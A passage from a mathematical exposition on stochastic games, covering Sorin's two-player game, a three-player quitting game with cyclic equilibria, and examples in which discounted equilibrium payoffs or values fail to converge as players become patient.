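Player 2 cannot do better by prolonging the game either. The counter stays positive before the exit, so player 2 can play Left at most a·n + M times in n stages. Player 2's average payoff before the exit is therefore at most a + M/n, and a ≤ 2(1 − a) because a ≤ 2/3. Overall, player 2 can gain at most 2/M in average reward by deviating.

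With a = 0.6 and M = 100, for example, the players receive (0.6, 0.8), and player 2 can gain at most 0.02. The exit occurs after about 13,000 stages on average, but this wait does not affect the average reward.

### Testing the four claims

Claim A holds because the discounted equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 2/3) at every λ.

Claim B fails. If g₁ and g₂ are the players' payoffs, every average-reward equilibrium payoff satisfies 2g₁ + g₂ = 2, while the discounted equilibrium payoff satisfies 2g₁ + g₂ = 5/3. So in every average-reward equilibrium, at least one player receives at least 1/9 more than under discounting.

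Claim C also fails. In the limit profile, player 1 never plays Top and player 2 plays Left with probability 1/2, so both players average 1/2. Player 2 can raise its own average to 1 by always playing Left.

To test claim D, suppose the players keep using the equilibrium for λ = 0.01, in which player 1 plays Top with probability 1/201. The next table shows what player 2 receives at other discount rates.

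| True discount rate | α | Player 2's payoff | Best reply | Payoff from best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.524 | Always Left | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.667 | 0.667 | Any | 0.667 |
| 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.917 | Always Right | 1.667 |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.990 | Always Right | 1.961 |

Under average reward, play is certain to exit and the payoffs are (1/2, 1). Player 2 can raise their own payoff from 1 to 2 by always playing Right and waiting for the exit, so claim D fails for every ε below 1. The same is true for the equilibrium at any other fixed λ.

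The payoff (1/2, 1) is an average-reward equilibrium payoff, with a = 1/2, but the players need different strategies to support it. Vrieze and Thuijsman used absorbing payoffs of this kind to construct average-reward ε-equilibria in other two-player absorbing games. Thuijsman (1992), in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games*, says Sorin's example inspired that work.

Choosing a different stationary profile would not help. As Thuijsman explains, player 2 has a reply to every stationary strategy of player 1 that earns player 2 at least 1 and leaves player 1 with 0. Player 2 always plays Right if player 1 plays Top with positive probability, and always plays Left otherwise. Player 1 would then want to change strategy. The game has no stationary average-reward ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/3.

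### Why patience does not help

In an ordinary repeated game, patient players can enforce agreements by threatening to punish deviations later. Renault and Ziliotto, in *Limit equilibrium payoffs in Stochastic Games*, recall that the discounted equilibrium payoffs of a repeated game converge to the set of feasible payoffs that give every player at least their min-max value. If Top did not end Sorin's game, it would be a repeated game with the same feasible payoffs and min-max values. The limit set would then be the triangle with corners (1/2, 2/3), (1/2, 1) and (2/3, 2/3), which includes all of Sorin's average-reward equilibrium payoffs.

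To receive average payoffs close to (0.6, 0.8), the players could agree that player 1 always plays Top and player 2 plays Left in three stages out of five. If player 2 played Right too often, player 1 could punish them afterwards.

In Sorin's game, player 1 cannot punish player 2 after an exit. If player 2 plays Right when player 1 plays Top, player 2 receives 2 forever instead of 0. Player 2 will therefore play Left only if it offers enough gain when play continues.

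The players might try to provide this incentive by promising player 2 a higher payoff later. Let w now be any equilibrium payoff of player 2, and let W be the larger of the payoffs that player 2 can expect from the next stage on after Left and after Right. Player 2's indifference condition gives

W − 2/3 ≥ (2 + λ)/[2(1 − λ)] · (w − 2/3).

So if player 2 receives more than 2/3 today, the promised excess over 2/3 must keep growing. At λ = 0.01, it must grow by about 1.5 per cent per stage. A payoff of 1 today would then require a promise of more than 2 after 93 stages, but 2 is the highest payoff in the game. At λ = 0.0001, the excess grows more slowly, and the same payoff requires an impossible promise only after about 9,200 stages. Both delays are a little over 0.9/λ, so greater patience postpones the impossible promise but does not remove it.

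Under average reward, a stage before the exit has no weight, and the promised payoff does not have to grow. Player 1's incentives differ in the same way. If player 2 plays Left with probability 0.6, exiting now is worth 0.6 to player 1, while waiting one stage before exiting is worth 0.4λ + 0.6(1 − λ) = 0.6 − 0.2λ. With discounting, player 1 therefore strictly prefers to exit at once, and player 2 will play Right if they expect this. Under average reward, waiting one stage does not reduce player 1's payoff.

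Very patient players can get close to the better payoffs if they forgo small gains from deviating. At λ = 0.000001, the strategies with a = 0.6 and M = 100 give discounted payoffs of about (0.597, 0.797), and neither player can gain more than about 0.023 by deviating. The only exact equilibrium at that λ gives (1/2, 2/3). The better payoffs do not appear in the limit because the limit argument uses exact equilibria at every λ.

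A known final stage does not help either. Sorin shows that (1/2, 2/3) is also the only equilibrium payoff of the n-stage game for every n. In the last stage, player 1 plays Top with probability 1/3 and player 2 tosses a coin. Suppose that the game with n − 1 stages has only this equilibrium payoff. With n stages left, player 2's indifference condition is

(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1) · 2/3] = 2sn + (1 − s)(n − 1) · 2/3.

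Its solution is s = 1/(2n + 1), the same probability as in the discounted game with λ = 1/n. Player 2 receives a total of 2n/3, or 2/3 per stage. In a 100-stage game, play exits before the end with probability 91 per cent, but on average two-thirds of the stages come before the exit. The stages before the exit also have a weight of two-thirds under discounting.

Sorin points out that a stricter definition of equilibrium would not make the discounted and average equilibrium payoffs overlap. For example, one could require strategies to remain an equilibrium after every history, including histories that should never occur. Such a requirement can only remove equilibria, and the two sets of payoffs are already disjoint.

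## A three-player game with no stationary average-reward equilibrium

Sorin's game has no stationary average-reward equilibrium, but its players can reach an approximate equilibrium if player 1 counts player 2's past actions. In a game with three players, there may be no past actions worth counting, and the players may have to take turns instead. *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) gives the standard example.

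### The game

At every stage, each of the three players continues or quits. While everyone continues, everyone earns 0. As soon as anyone quits, the game ends, and the players receive these payoffs at that stage and forever after:

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (play continues) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
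| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs depend on the players' order in a circle, with player 1 before player 2, player 2 before player 3, and player 3 before player 1. A lone quitter gets 1, the next player gets 3 and the previous player gets 0. Any player who quits gets 1 if the previous player continues and 0 if the previous player also quits, whatever the third player does. A player who continues while both others quit gets 1.

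Thuijsman points out that while the game lasts, the only possible history is that every player has continued at every stage. A strategy can therefore depend only on the stage number, and strategies of that kind guaranteed player 1 nothing in the Big Match. Threats are useless too, because any visible deviation ends the game.

### The discounted equilibrium

The stationary discounted equilibrium follows from the table by direct calculation. Suppose that each player quits with probability q at every stage, and let v be a player's discounted payoff. Quitting is worth 1 − q, the probability that the previous player continues. A player who continues gets 3 with probability q(1 − q), when only the previous player quits, and 1 with probability q², when both others quit. With probability (1 − q)², the game goes on, which is worth (1 − λ)v. Both actions must be worth v, so v = 1 − q and

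1 − q = 3q(1 − q) + q² + (1 − λ)(1 − q)³.

This simplifies to

λ(1 − q)³ = q + q² − q³.

As q rises from 0 to 1, the left side falls to 0 and the right side rises from 0 to 1, so the equation has exactly one solution, which is close to λ when λ is small. At λ = 0.01 (δ = 0.99), each player quits with probability 0.0096 and receives 0.990.

There is no other stationary equilibrium, even if the players may use different probabilities. If player 3 never quit, player 1 would quit at once, player 2 would wait to collect 3, and player 3 would get 0 instead of the 1 available by quitting. If player 3 always quit, player 1 would never do so, and the same argument would apply with the players relabelled. All three players must therefore randomise. If a player's predecessor in the circle quits with probability a and the successor with probability b, the player is indifferent when

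b = 1 − (1 − 2a)/[(1 − λ)(1 − a)² + 2a].

Here a must be below 1/2, because otherwise b would be at least 1, and in this range b increases with a. Applying the formula three times gives back the first probability. Because the formula is increasing, this can happen only if each step leaves the probability unchanged, so all three probabilities are equal.

### What breaks in the limit

The chance that someone quits at a given stage is about 3λ, so the α formula gives the payoff of 0 before the exit a weight of about 1/4, however small λ is. The next table shows one player's payoff from each of three strategies when the other two quit with probability q, in the limit as λ tends to 0. In the second column, discounting is again represented as a chance λ that the game is cut off after each stage.

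| Strategy | Chance that someone quits before the game is cut off | Average payoff once someone quits | Discounted payoff | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quit with probability q | 3/4 | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Never quit | 2/3 | 3/2 | 1 | 3/2 |

Under discounting, a player who waits can expect a better payoff when someone quits, but the delay reduces the value of that payoff by exactly as much as the player gains. Under average reward, the delay doesn't reduce the payoff, so each player would rather let the others quit.

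Claim D therefore fails. If the players keep using the equilibrium for λ = 0.01, each has an average reward of 1.327, while a player who deviates by never quitting gets 1.498. The gain from deviating is 0.171 here and 0.167 for the equilibrium at λ = 0.001. It tends to 1/6 as λ tends to 0, so greater patience does not eliminate the incentive to deviate.

Claim C fails because nobody ever quits in the limit profile. Everyone's average reward is 0, and any player could get 1 by quitting.

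The discounted payoffs tend to (1, 1, 1), so claim A holds. Claim B fails because the players' payoffs add up to 4 in every average-reward equilibrium of this game, while the payoffs in the limit add up to only 3.

### Why no stationary profile works

Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze proved that for small enough ε the game has no stationary average-reward ε-equilibrium, whether or not it comes from discounting. One way to see this is to suppose that such a profile exists for every ε > 0 and let ε tend to 0. Some sequence of these profiles converges, and in the limit either someone quits with positive probability or nobody ever quits. Solan and Vieille (2001) use the same two cases for a four-player game in *Quitting games - An Example*.

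If someone quits in the limit, the limit profile is itself an exact equilibrium. Suppose all three players randomise. Then the discounted calculation applies with λ = 0, so they all use the same q, and q + q² − q³ = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is q = 0. Suppose instead that player 3 never quits. Then player 1 quits at once unless player 2 never quits, and player 2 does not quit if player 1 is about to. So only player 1 quits, and player 3 gets 0 instead of 1. If player 3 always quits, player 1 never does, so again one player never quits.

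If nobody quits in the limit, the quitting probabilities along the sequence approach zero, and two players almost never quit together. Somebody must quit eventually, since otherwise everyone would get 0 and any one of them could get 1 by quitting. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the limiting probabilities that player 1, 2 or 3, respectively, ends the game. Player 1 then receives z₁ + 3z₃, and the other players' payoffs follow by symmetry.

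- If all three probabilities are positive, some player receives at least 4/3, because the payoffs add up to 4. That player gets only 1 from their own quitting, so they must average more than 4/3 when someone else ends the game. They would gain by never quitting.
- If one probability is 0, say z₃, player 1 receives only z₁. Quitting at once is worth 1, so z₁ must be 1. But then player 3 receives 0 and would also gain by quitting.

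The symmetric discounted equilibrium belongs to the first case, with all three probabilities equal to 1/3.

### Taking turns

The game has an average-reward equilibrium in which player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first stage, player 2 does so at the second and player 3 at the third. The cycle then repeats until someone quits, and everyone continues when it is not their turn. The payoff vector g satisfies

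g = ½(1, 3, 0) + ¼(0, 1, 3) + ⅛(3, 0, 1) + ⅛g,

so g = (1, 2, 1). If player 1 does not quit at the first stage, player 2 takes over player 1's position in the cycle, and the payoffs from then on are (1, 1, 2).

Solan checks each player's choice at the first stage:

| | Payoff from quitting | Payoff from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 | ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½ | ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2 |
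| Player 3 | ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1 | ½ · 0 + ½ · 2 = 1 |

No player gains by deviating at this stage or, by symmetry, at any other stage. A player cannot gain by deviating forever either, because the other two still quit on their turns and the game soon ends.

The same strategies form a uniform ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. Everyone earns 0 before the exit and no payoff is negative, so the expected average over the first n stages never falls as n grows. Solan and Vieille use this property to show that average-reward and uniform equilibrium payoffs coincide in a related class of games. Here it implies that a player who deviates never earns more in a finite game than in the infinite one, where the deviation yields at most the equilibrium payoff. The equilibrium's average payoffs come within ε of (1, 2, 1) once the horizon is long enough. The same argument applies to discounted games.

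### The triangle of equilibrium payoffs

Solan presents the equilibria in a picture he credits to Nicolas Vieille. The three payoff vectors for a lone quitter, (1, 3, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (3, 0, 1), are the corners of a large triangle, where the coordinates of every point add up to 4. For each player, the points that give that player exactly 1 form a line. The three lines enclose a smaller triangle with corners (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 1), inside which every player gets more than 1. The equilibrium payoffs are the points on the edges of this smaller triangle.

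A player who quits with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 must be indifferent between quitting and continuing, so their payoff is 1 both now and if play continues. While player 1 is randomising, the payoff vector therefore moves along player 1's line. It moves away from (1, 3, 0), since the current payoff is a weighted average of (1, 3, 0) and the payoff from continuing. Starting from (1, 2, 1), it reaches (1, 1, 2) once player 1's total probability of quitting reaches 1/2. If player 1 kept randomising beyond that corner, player 2's payoff would fall below 1 and player 2 would quit first. So player 2 starts randomising instead, which moves the payoffs to (2, 1, 1). Player 3 then moves them back to (1, 2, 1) in the same way.

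Play can also start partway along an edge. For payoffs of (1, 1.5, 1.5), player 1 first quits with probability 1/4, and then the regular cycle begins with player 2. The players cannot reverse the order, and neither waiting player can take over early, because both receive more than 1 in the middle of an edge.

#### Why there are no other equilibrium payoffs

For exact equilibria, this can be proved by looking at how far a player's payoff falls below 1.

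1. No player ever quits for certain. If player 1 did, player 2 would continue and player 3 would quit, but player 1 would then rather continue and collect 3.

2. Suppose that at some stage a player expects 1 − s, where s is positive and is the largest shortfall among the three players. Let a and b be the probabilities that the previous and next players quit. Quitting is worth 1 − a, so a is at least s. The previous player is willing to quit and so expects exactly 1 − b, which means that b is at most s. If w is the first player's payoff once everyone has continued, then

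   3a(1 − b) + ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)w ≤ 1 − s.

   Rearranging and using b ≤ s gives

   1 − w ≥ a(2 − b)/[(1 − a)(1 − b)] ≥ 2a ≥ 2s.

The shortfall at least doubles at every stage, which is impossible because payoffs cannot fall below 0. So every player always expects at least 1.

3. A player who quits expects 1 minus the probability that the previous player quits, so the previous player must be continuing. Any two of the three players are neighbours in the circle, and therefore at most one player can quit at any stage.

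4. The game must end, because players who expected it to go on forever would expect 0. The payoffs therefore add up to 4, and the first player who may quit gets exactly 1. These conditions describe the edges of the small triangle.

*Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* also covers limits of ε-equilibrium payoffs. *Sunspot Equilibrium in General Quitting Games* (2018) credits it with identifying all the uniform equilibrium payoffs. *Algorithms for Computing Equilibrium Payoffs in Quitting Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues, 2022) also cites it for the result that the boundary of the triangle, but not its interior, consists of equilibrium payoffs.

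The picture also shows why the discounted equilibrium fails under average reward. The limit of its payoffs, (1, 1, 1), lies outside the plane of the triangle. If the players keep using the equilibrium for a fixed small λ, their average rewards are close to (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), the centre of the small triangle. Each player then gets more than 1, so nobody is willing to quit.

### The order of moves

Solan and Vieille note in *Quitting games - An Example* that every two-player quitting game has stationary ε-equilibria. With three players, payoffs can depend on who is likely to quit first, second and third. A stationary profile cannot specify that order because it prescribes the same probabilities at every stage.

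The order of the players' turns can also disappear in the limit when each turn is spread over many stages. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues replace each turn with k stages, and the player whose turn it is quits with probability 1 − (1/2)^(1/k) at each stage. The total chance of quitting during a turn is still 1/2, and the profile is an exact average-reward equilibrium with payoffs (1, 2, 1) for every k. The chance of quitting at each stage is about 0.7 per cent when k = 100 and tends to 0 as k grows, so the profiles converge to the one in which nobody ever quits. Even without discounting, a limit of exact average-reward equilibria can therefore fail to be even an ε-equilibrium.

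Discounting does not rule out taking turns. Suppose that λ is small and that the player whose turn it is quits with probability y. That player is indifferent if

(1 − λ)²(1 − y)[3y + (1 − λ)(1 − y)] = 1.

One solution, y, tends to 1/2 as λ tends to 0. At λ = 0.01, y = 0.476, and taking turns is an exact discounted equilibrium with payoffs of about (1, 1.946, 1.010), which tend to (1, 2, 1) as λ tends to 0. If the players keep using these strategies under average reward, no player can gain more than 0.02 by deviating, compared with 0.171 for the stationary equilibrium at the same λ. The limit argument fails in this game because it starts from stationary equilibria, whereas in Sorin's game every discounted equilibrium gives the wrong payoffs, including those whose strategies depend on the history.

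The limit can preserve the order if one measures time differently. *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues, 2020) replaces the stage number with the probability that the game has already ended. On this scale, the slow version of taking turns looks almost the same for every large k: only player 1 may quit from 0 to 1/2, only player 2 from 1/2 to 3/4, only player 3 from 3/4 to 7/8, and so on. If all three players instead quit with the same tiny probability at every stage, they share the whole interval equally. Both kinds of profile converge to "never quit" in the usual sense, but their descriptions on the new scale, called absorption paths, remain distinct.

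The average reward is continuous in these paths, and every sequence of them has a convergent subsequence, so no probability of exit disappears in the limit. When players quit gradually, a path describes an equilibrium if each player always expects at least their payoff from quitting alone, and exactly that payoff whenever they might quit. Taking turns meets this condition, but equal sharing does not, because each player then expects 4/3 and would rather wait than quit.

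Solan later extended the idea of taking turns to all three-player absorbing games. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* uses the same periodic construction to prove that every three-player stopping game has an ε-equilibrium, even when the payoffs from quitting vary randomly over time.

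## Games in which discounted payoffs have no limit

Claim A, that discounted equilibrium payoffs converge, has held in every game discussed so far. It can fail in a finite game with an observed state if the equilibria may use strategies with memory. Zero-sum values can also diverge if the players have infinitely many actions or cannot see the state.

### Stationary equilibrium payoffs converge

With a Puiseux series, one can select one stationary equilibrium for each λ so that the payoffs converge. Renault and Ziliotto prove the stronger result that in a finite game, the whole set of stationary equilibrium payoffs converges as λ tends to 0. Here, two sets are within ε of each other if every point of each lies within ε of some point of the other.

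Their proof uses a general theorem about families of sets described by finitely many polynomial inequalities. The argument behind the theorem starts with the distance from a fixed payoff vector z to the set of stationary equilibrium payoffs at λ. Finitely many polynomial conditions also describe this distance as a function of λ, so it cannot oscillate forever and must have a limit. Moving z changes the distance by no more than the amount z moves, so the distances converge uniformly over all possible payoffs, and therefore the sets converge.

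In the fishery, the indifference condition q(1 − q) = λ/(1 − λ) has two solutions for λ below 1/5, one near 0 and one near 1 when λ is small. Each boat can use either solution, which gives four equilibria. "Always overfish" is a fifth. As λ tends to 0, the set of payoffs from these five equilibria converges to the four points (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0).

### An agreement that needs exactly the right discount rate

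Renault and Ziliotto then show that the set of all equilibrium payoffs, including those from strategies with memory, need not converge. Their first example has three steps.

1. Player 1 stops or passes. If player 1 stops, the players receive (1/2, 0) at this and every later stage. If player 1 passes, they receive (1/2, 1/2) at this stage.
2. Player 2 stops or passes. Either way, they receive (1/2, 1/2) at this stage. If player 2 stops, they receive (0, 1/2) at every later stage.
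3. If both have passed, they play the following game, in which asterisks again mark absorbing payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 0) | (−1, −1)\* |
| Bottom | (−1, −1)\* | (0, 1)\* |

One stationary equilibrium is the same at every λ. Player 1 stops. Player 2 would also stop if play got that far, and in the last state they would play Top and Left forever. Its payoffs are (1/2, 0), and all four claims hold for this equilibrium.

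The players reach the last state in equilibrium only if it is worth at least 1/2 to each of them, because otherwise one of them would have stopped. No stage there pays more than 1 in total, so each must receive exactly 1/2 and they can never risk a mismatch. That rules out randomising. They have to play Top and Left for a fixed number N of stages and then Bottom and Right. Player 1 earns 1 for N stages and 0 afterwards, which is worth 1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ. The agreement therefore works only if

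(1 − λ)ᴺ = 1/2, or δᴺ = 1/2 in terms of the discount factor.

At λ = 0.01, no whole number N satisfies this equation. With N = 69, player 2 would receive 0.49984 in the last state and would rather stop. With N = 68, player 1 would receive 0.495 and would not pass. The only equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 0). At λ = 1 − 2^(−1/69), or about 0.009995, the agreement with N = 69 gives both players exactly 1/2. Player 1 is then indifferent between stopping and passing and can choose at random, so every payoff (1/2, y) with y between 0 and 1/2 is an equilibrium payoff.

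There are 624 such special rates between 0.001 and 0.01, and infinitely many below 0.001. As λ tends to 0, the set of equilibrium payoffs keeps switching between a single point and a segment of length 1/2. The same happens in games with a known last stage. When there are at least two stages, the set is the segment if the number of stages is even and the single point if it is odd.

The algebraic proof does not apply because a strategy with memory is not a finite list of probabilities. Such a strategy can specify any N, so the polynomials can have arbitrarily high degree. Finitely many polynomial conditions on λ can describe only finitely many points and intervals, so they cannot describe the special rates, which are infinitely many separate points.

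The only uniform equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 0). For any small λ, the players can come close to (1/2, 1/2) by choosing N near 0.69/λ, which requires them to know λ. If they fix N and become more patient, the weight of the N stages tends to 0, and so does player 1's payoff in the last state. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* also states that every convergent selection of equilibrium payoffs in this game tends to (1/2, 0), and recommends this payoff as the prediction for very patient players.

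### Coin tosses and small changes in payoffs

Convergence is restored if both players see a fair coin tossed when they reach the last state. They play Top and Left forever after heads, and Bottom and Right forever after tails. Each expects 1/2 before the toss, so the equilibrium payoffs form the whole segment at every λ. Tossing the coin before the game starts does not restore convergence, because player 2 would stop after seeing heads. Renault and Ziliotto show that no other device that sends messages only before play begins restores it either.

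The first example depends on exact payoffs, because there is at most one way to divide the last state equally. The second still holds after small changes to all the payoffs. One version of it is the following absorbing game, in which play continues only after Top and Left.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0) | (−6, −6)\* |
| Middle | (1, 1)\* | (0, 0)\* |
| Bottom | (−6, −6)\* | (3, 0)\* |

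Player 1 can get a payoff of 1 immediately by playing Middle against Left. Or the players can play Top and Left for N stages and then Bottom and Right, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3(1 − λ)ᴺ and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 1 is willing to randomise between these plans only if 3(1 − λ)ᴺ = 1. At discount rates λ that satisfy this equation for some N, every payoff (1, y) with y between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium payoff.

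At all other rates, player 2 receives either 0 or 1 in equilibrium. The possible payoffs are (1, 1), (3(1 − λ)ᴺ, 0) for every N that gives player 1 at least 1, and (0.3, 0), which comes from an equilibrium in which both players randomise at the first stage. Small changes in the payoffs shift the special rates slightly, but infinitely many remain near 0, and at other rates player 2's payoffs stay close to 0 or 1.

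In this game, messages before play starts are enough to restore convergence. If a public lottery first selects the equilibrium, the possible payoffs fill the triangle with corners (1, 1), (0.3, 0) and (3, 0) at every λ.

### Transition probabilities that oscillate

A zero-sum game has only one equilibrium payoff at each λ, so switching between equilibria cannot cause divergence. If the game is also finite, its discounted value converges by the Bewley–Kohlberg theorem. In *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value*, Vigeral (2013) constructed a game with four states and infinitely many actions, whose discounted value has no limit.

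The construction grew out of a finite game. Player 1 earns 1 per stage in a good state and −1 in a bad one, and each player either stays or quits. If exactly one player quits, play moves to the other state. If both quit, the current payoff becomes permanent with probability p₊ in the good state and p₋ in the bad state. Otherwise, play remains where it is. The value from either state tends to

(√p₊ − √p₋)/(√p₊ + √p₋).

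In the finite game, p₊ and p₋ are fixed numbers. Vigeral instead lets each player choose any number from 0 to 1/16 and makes all the transition probabilities continuous functions of the two choices. The optimal choices change with λ, so the balance between the two states can change too.

Vigeral chose the values first, sin(ln λ)/16 + √λ from the good state and sin(ln λ)/16 − √λ from the bad one, and then solved Shapley's equation for the transition probabilities. In the resulting game, each player's optimal choice is the number λ. The sine completes a full cycle each time λ falls by a factor of about 535, so the values have no limit as λ tends to 0.

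Under optimal play, moving between the two states takes on the order of 1/√λ stages, and a payoff takes on the order of 1/λ stages to become permanent. Play therefore switches between the states many times before a payoff becomes permanent. At λ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, play spends about 53 per cent of that time in the good state, and both values are close to 1/16. At λ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷, it spends about 47 per cent there, and both values are close to −1/16.

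Shapley's equation still determines the values, but the transition probabilities oscillate infinitely often as the players' choices tend to 0. Finitely many polynomial conditions cannot describe such functions, so the values have no Puiseux series. Vigeral points out that relabelling the actions can make the transition functions as smooth as one likes without changing any value, so a lack of smoothness is not why the values fail to converge.

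Discounted values still converge in games with infinite action sets if the game has a simpler description. Bolte, Gaubert and Vigeral (2018) prove this in *Definable Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* for games in which, for example, polynomials describe both the action sets and the transition probabilities. The payoffs can be any continuous functions of the actions.

### Gaps between the available risks

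Renault gives a simpler game with no limit value, in which the transition probabilities are polynomials but one action set has gaps. Player 1's payoff is 0 in one state and 1 in the other. In the state with payoff 0, player 1 picks a number α. Play then moves to the other state with probability α, and the payoff stays at 0 forever with probability α². In the state with payoff 1, player 2 picks a number β. Play then moves back with probability β, and the payoff stays at 1 forever with probability β².

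Each player wants to leave the state that favours the opponent. A small α makes the exit safer but slower: player 1 waits about 1/α stages and runs a risk of about α of getting stuck. Write α = c√λ. If discounting again stands for a chance λ that the game ends after each stage, the chance that it ends during the wait is about √λ/c, and the chance of getting stuck is about c√λ. If player 2 uses β = b√λ, the same calculation applies in the other state. The value depends on where play finally ends or gets stuck, so for small λ it is close to

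(b + 1/b) / [(b + 1/b) + (c + 1/c)].

Player 1 wants to minimize c + 1/c and player 2 wants to minimize b + 1/b, so the best choice for each is 1. Player 2 can pick any β up to 1/2, and so can always achieve b = 1 when λ is small. Player 1 can pick only 0 or one of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. If √λ is one of these nonzero numbers, then player 1 can achieve c = 1 and the value is close to 1/2. If √λ is half of one of them, the best available choices are c = 2 and c = 1/2, which both give c + 1/c = 5/2 and a value close to 4/9. The value therefore moves between 1/2 and 4/9 each time λ falls by a factor of 16. Finitely many polynomial conditions cannot describe player 1's infinite list of separate actions.

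### When the players cannot see the state

In *Zero-sum repeated games*, Ziliotto (2013) produced the same kind of gap with only seven states, two actions per player and two public signals. The players see each other's actions and know their current payoffs, but the signals are their only other information about the state. Only one player's action matters at each stage. All four claims would hold in such a game if the players observed the state.

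Again, player 1 receives 0 on one side of the game and 1 on the other, and each player tries to leave the side unfavourable to them. Quitting moves play to the other side unless the state is dangerous, in which case the unfavourable payoff becomes permanent. The player who can quit does not know whether the state is safe or dangerous. If that player waits, a favourable or an unfavourable signal appears with equal probability, and an unfavourable signal means the state is certainly dangerous.

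For player 1, each consecutive favourable signal halves the probability of danger, so quitting after n of them carries a risk of 2⁻ⁿ. For player 2, the risk falls by a factor of four after every second favourable signal. Player 1 can therefore choose among the risks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but player 2 only among 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on.

Reaching a risk of r takes about 2/r stages on average, so the best risk is close to √(2λ). At λ = 2^(−4m−1), where m is a whole number, both players can choose this risk, and the value tends to 1/2 as m grows. At λ = 2^(−4m−3), only player 1 can choose it, while player 2 must take half or twice the best risk, and the value tends to (5/2)/(5/2 + 2) = 5/9. The next table uses Ziliotto's exact formula for the value when play starts on the side where the payoff is 1.

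| λ | Player 1's risk | Player 2's risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹³ ≈ 0.00012 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 0.508 |
| 2⁻¹⁵ ≈ 0.000031 | 1/128 | 1/256 | 0.559 |
| 2⁻¹⁷ ≈ 0.0000076 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 0.502 |
| 2⁻¹⁹ ≈ 0.0000019 | 1/512 | 1/1,024 | 0.556 |

Although everything in the description of this game is finite, the players must base their actions on their shared belief about the state, and infinitely many beliefs can arise. If each belief counts as a state, Shapley's equation becomes an infinite system, and the elimination argument does not apply.

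Ziliotto's example disproved two conjectures of Jean-François Mertens. One was that discounted and finite-horizon values converge to the same limit in every zero-sum repeated game, including games with imperfect information. The other was that a player who knows at least as much as the opponent can guarantee this limit in all long games. Ziliotto also constructed a related game in which neither the discounted nor the finite-horizon values converge.

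Discounted values can oscillate across almost the whole range of payoffs. In *Limit value in stochastic games*, Renault presents versions with six states and payoffs between 0 and 1. For any ε > 0, the values in some version keep returning both to about 1 − ε or higher and to about ε or lower. One player can choose only risks that are powers of 1/n, and the other only powers of 1/(n + 1). When n is large, neighbouring risks are far apart, so a player whose best risk lies between two available ones loses much more than in Ziliotto's game.

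### A game with no convergent selection

*Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* extends this construction to games that are not zero-sum. In a hidden stochastic game, the players see past actions and a public signal about the state. The paper's examples include firms that extract a natural resource without knowing how much remains. The fishery would be such a game if the crews could not tell how many fish were left.

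The main example has 13 states and four actions per player, and treats both players alike. With one choice of its parameters, the equilibrium payoffs behave as follows:

- along one sequence of λ's tending to 0, they are exactly the pairs in which each player receives between 0.25 and 0.35;
- along another such sequence, they are exactly the pairs in which each player receives between 0.65 and 0.75.

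The two squares are disjoint, so no selection of equilibrium payoffs converges as the discount factor tends to one. Some equilibria use actions that depend only on the current belief, but their payoffs also move back and forth between the squares.

Neither of the earlier remedies works. The squares already include everything the players could achieve with coin tosses or a mediator, even one who sends messages throughout the game. The payoffs also still diverge after any change of at most 0.00125 in the stage payoffs. Some limits still exist in games with hidden states. Yamamoto (2019), in *Stochastic games with hidden states*, finds that, under very general conditions, the set of feasible payoffs that give each player at least the min-max value stops depending on the initial belief as the players become patient.

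In Sorin's game, someone who knows only that the players discount can predict their payoffs, and the average-reward game also has equilibrium payoffs, though different ones. In the hidden game, someone who knows that λ is extremely small still cannot tell whether each player will receive about 0.3 or about 0.7, and there is no uniform equilibrium payoff to predict instead.

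## Conditions under which discounted equilibria do carry over

In most of the failures so far, an irreversible event becomes rarer as λ shrinks. If no strategies can make moves between states arbitrarily rare, the limit argument works for any number of players. Some other restrictions on a game make every discounted equilibrium carry over, while some ensure this only for the best one. Others guarantee that an average-reward equilibrium exists, although discounted equilibria need not lead to it.

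### Irreducible games

In an irreducible game, play reaches every state from every other under every stationary profile. Sobel (1971), in *Noncooperative Stochastic Games*, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that such games have stationary average-reward equilibria. Rogers had reached nearly the same results using Kakutani's theorem. Federgruen, Vrieze and Wanrooy, in *On the existence of discounted and average return equilibrium policies*, treated both discounted and average-reward equilibria for any number of players. The following proof starts from discounted equilibria and also shows how small λ must be.

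Take a stationary profile x with transition matrix P, and let r be one player's vector of expected stage payoffs. Play has a single recurrent class, so the player's average reward g is the same from every starting state. The equation

g + h = r + Ph

then has a solution h, which is unique up to an added constant. This is the bias defined for a single decision maker, and it measures the relative value of each state.

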